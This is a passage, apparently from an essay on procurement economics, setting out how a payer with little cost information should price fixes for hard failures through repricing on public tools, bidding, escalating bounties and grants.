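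The payer should reprice fixes based on public tools, not on a contractor's own costs. Otherwise, a team that finds a way to fix all four hard failures for $100,000 each has a strong reason to hide it. If the team reveals its costs after the first fix and the payer cuts the price from $1.0 million to $100,000, the team loses $2.7 million on the other three. It would earn more by working slowly and reporting high costs. Under a rule based on public tools, the team keeps its profit until somebody publishes an equally good method. The payer lets the team earn some profit above its costs but gets the fixes sooner.

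### An order of choice

A payer with little information about costs can work through these steps:

1. Run the best public repair tool, ask developers what they have already scheduled, and remove those failures from the list.
2. If several independent teams can do the work, ask for bids and score them on price and on the chance that nobody would otherwise make the fix.
3. If there are too few bidders but the payer can audit their spending, offer a choice between a low fixed price and reimbursement.
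4. If neither is possible, post a low bounty and raise it on a published schedule. The ceiling should be the value of a fix multiplied by the chance that it would not happen anyway.
5. If nobody accepts at the ceiling, consider a grant to a team with a promising approach, or leave the failure alone.

Under any of these rules, the payer should set separate budgets for different kinds of failure, a minimum improvement where the measure is noisy, and an expiry date. If the payer can wait, it can start with a few failures and use the bids and results to set prices for the rest.
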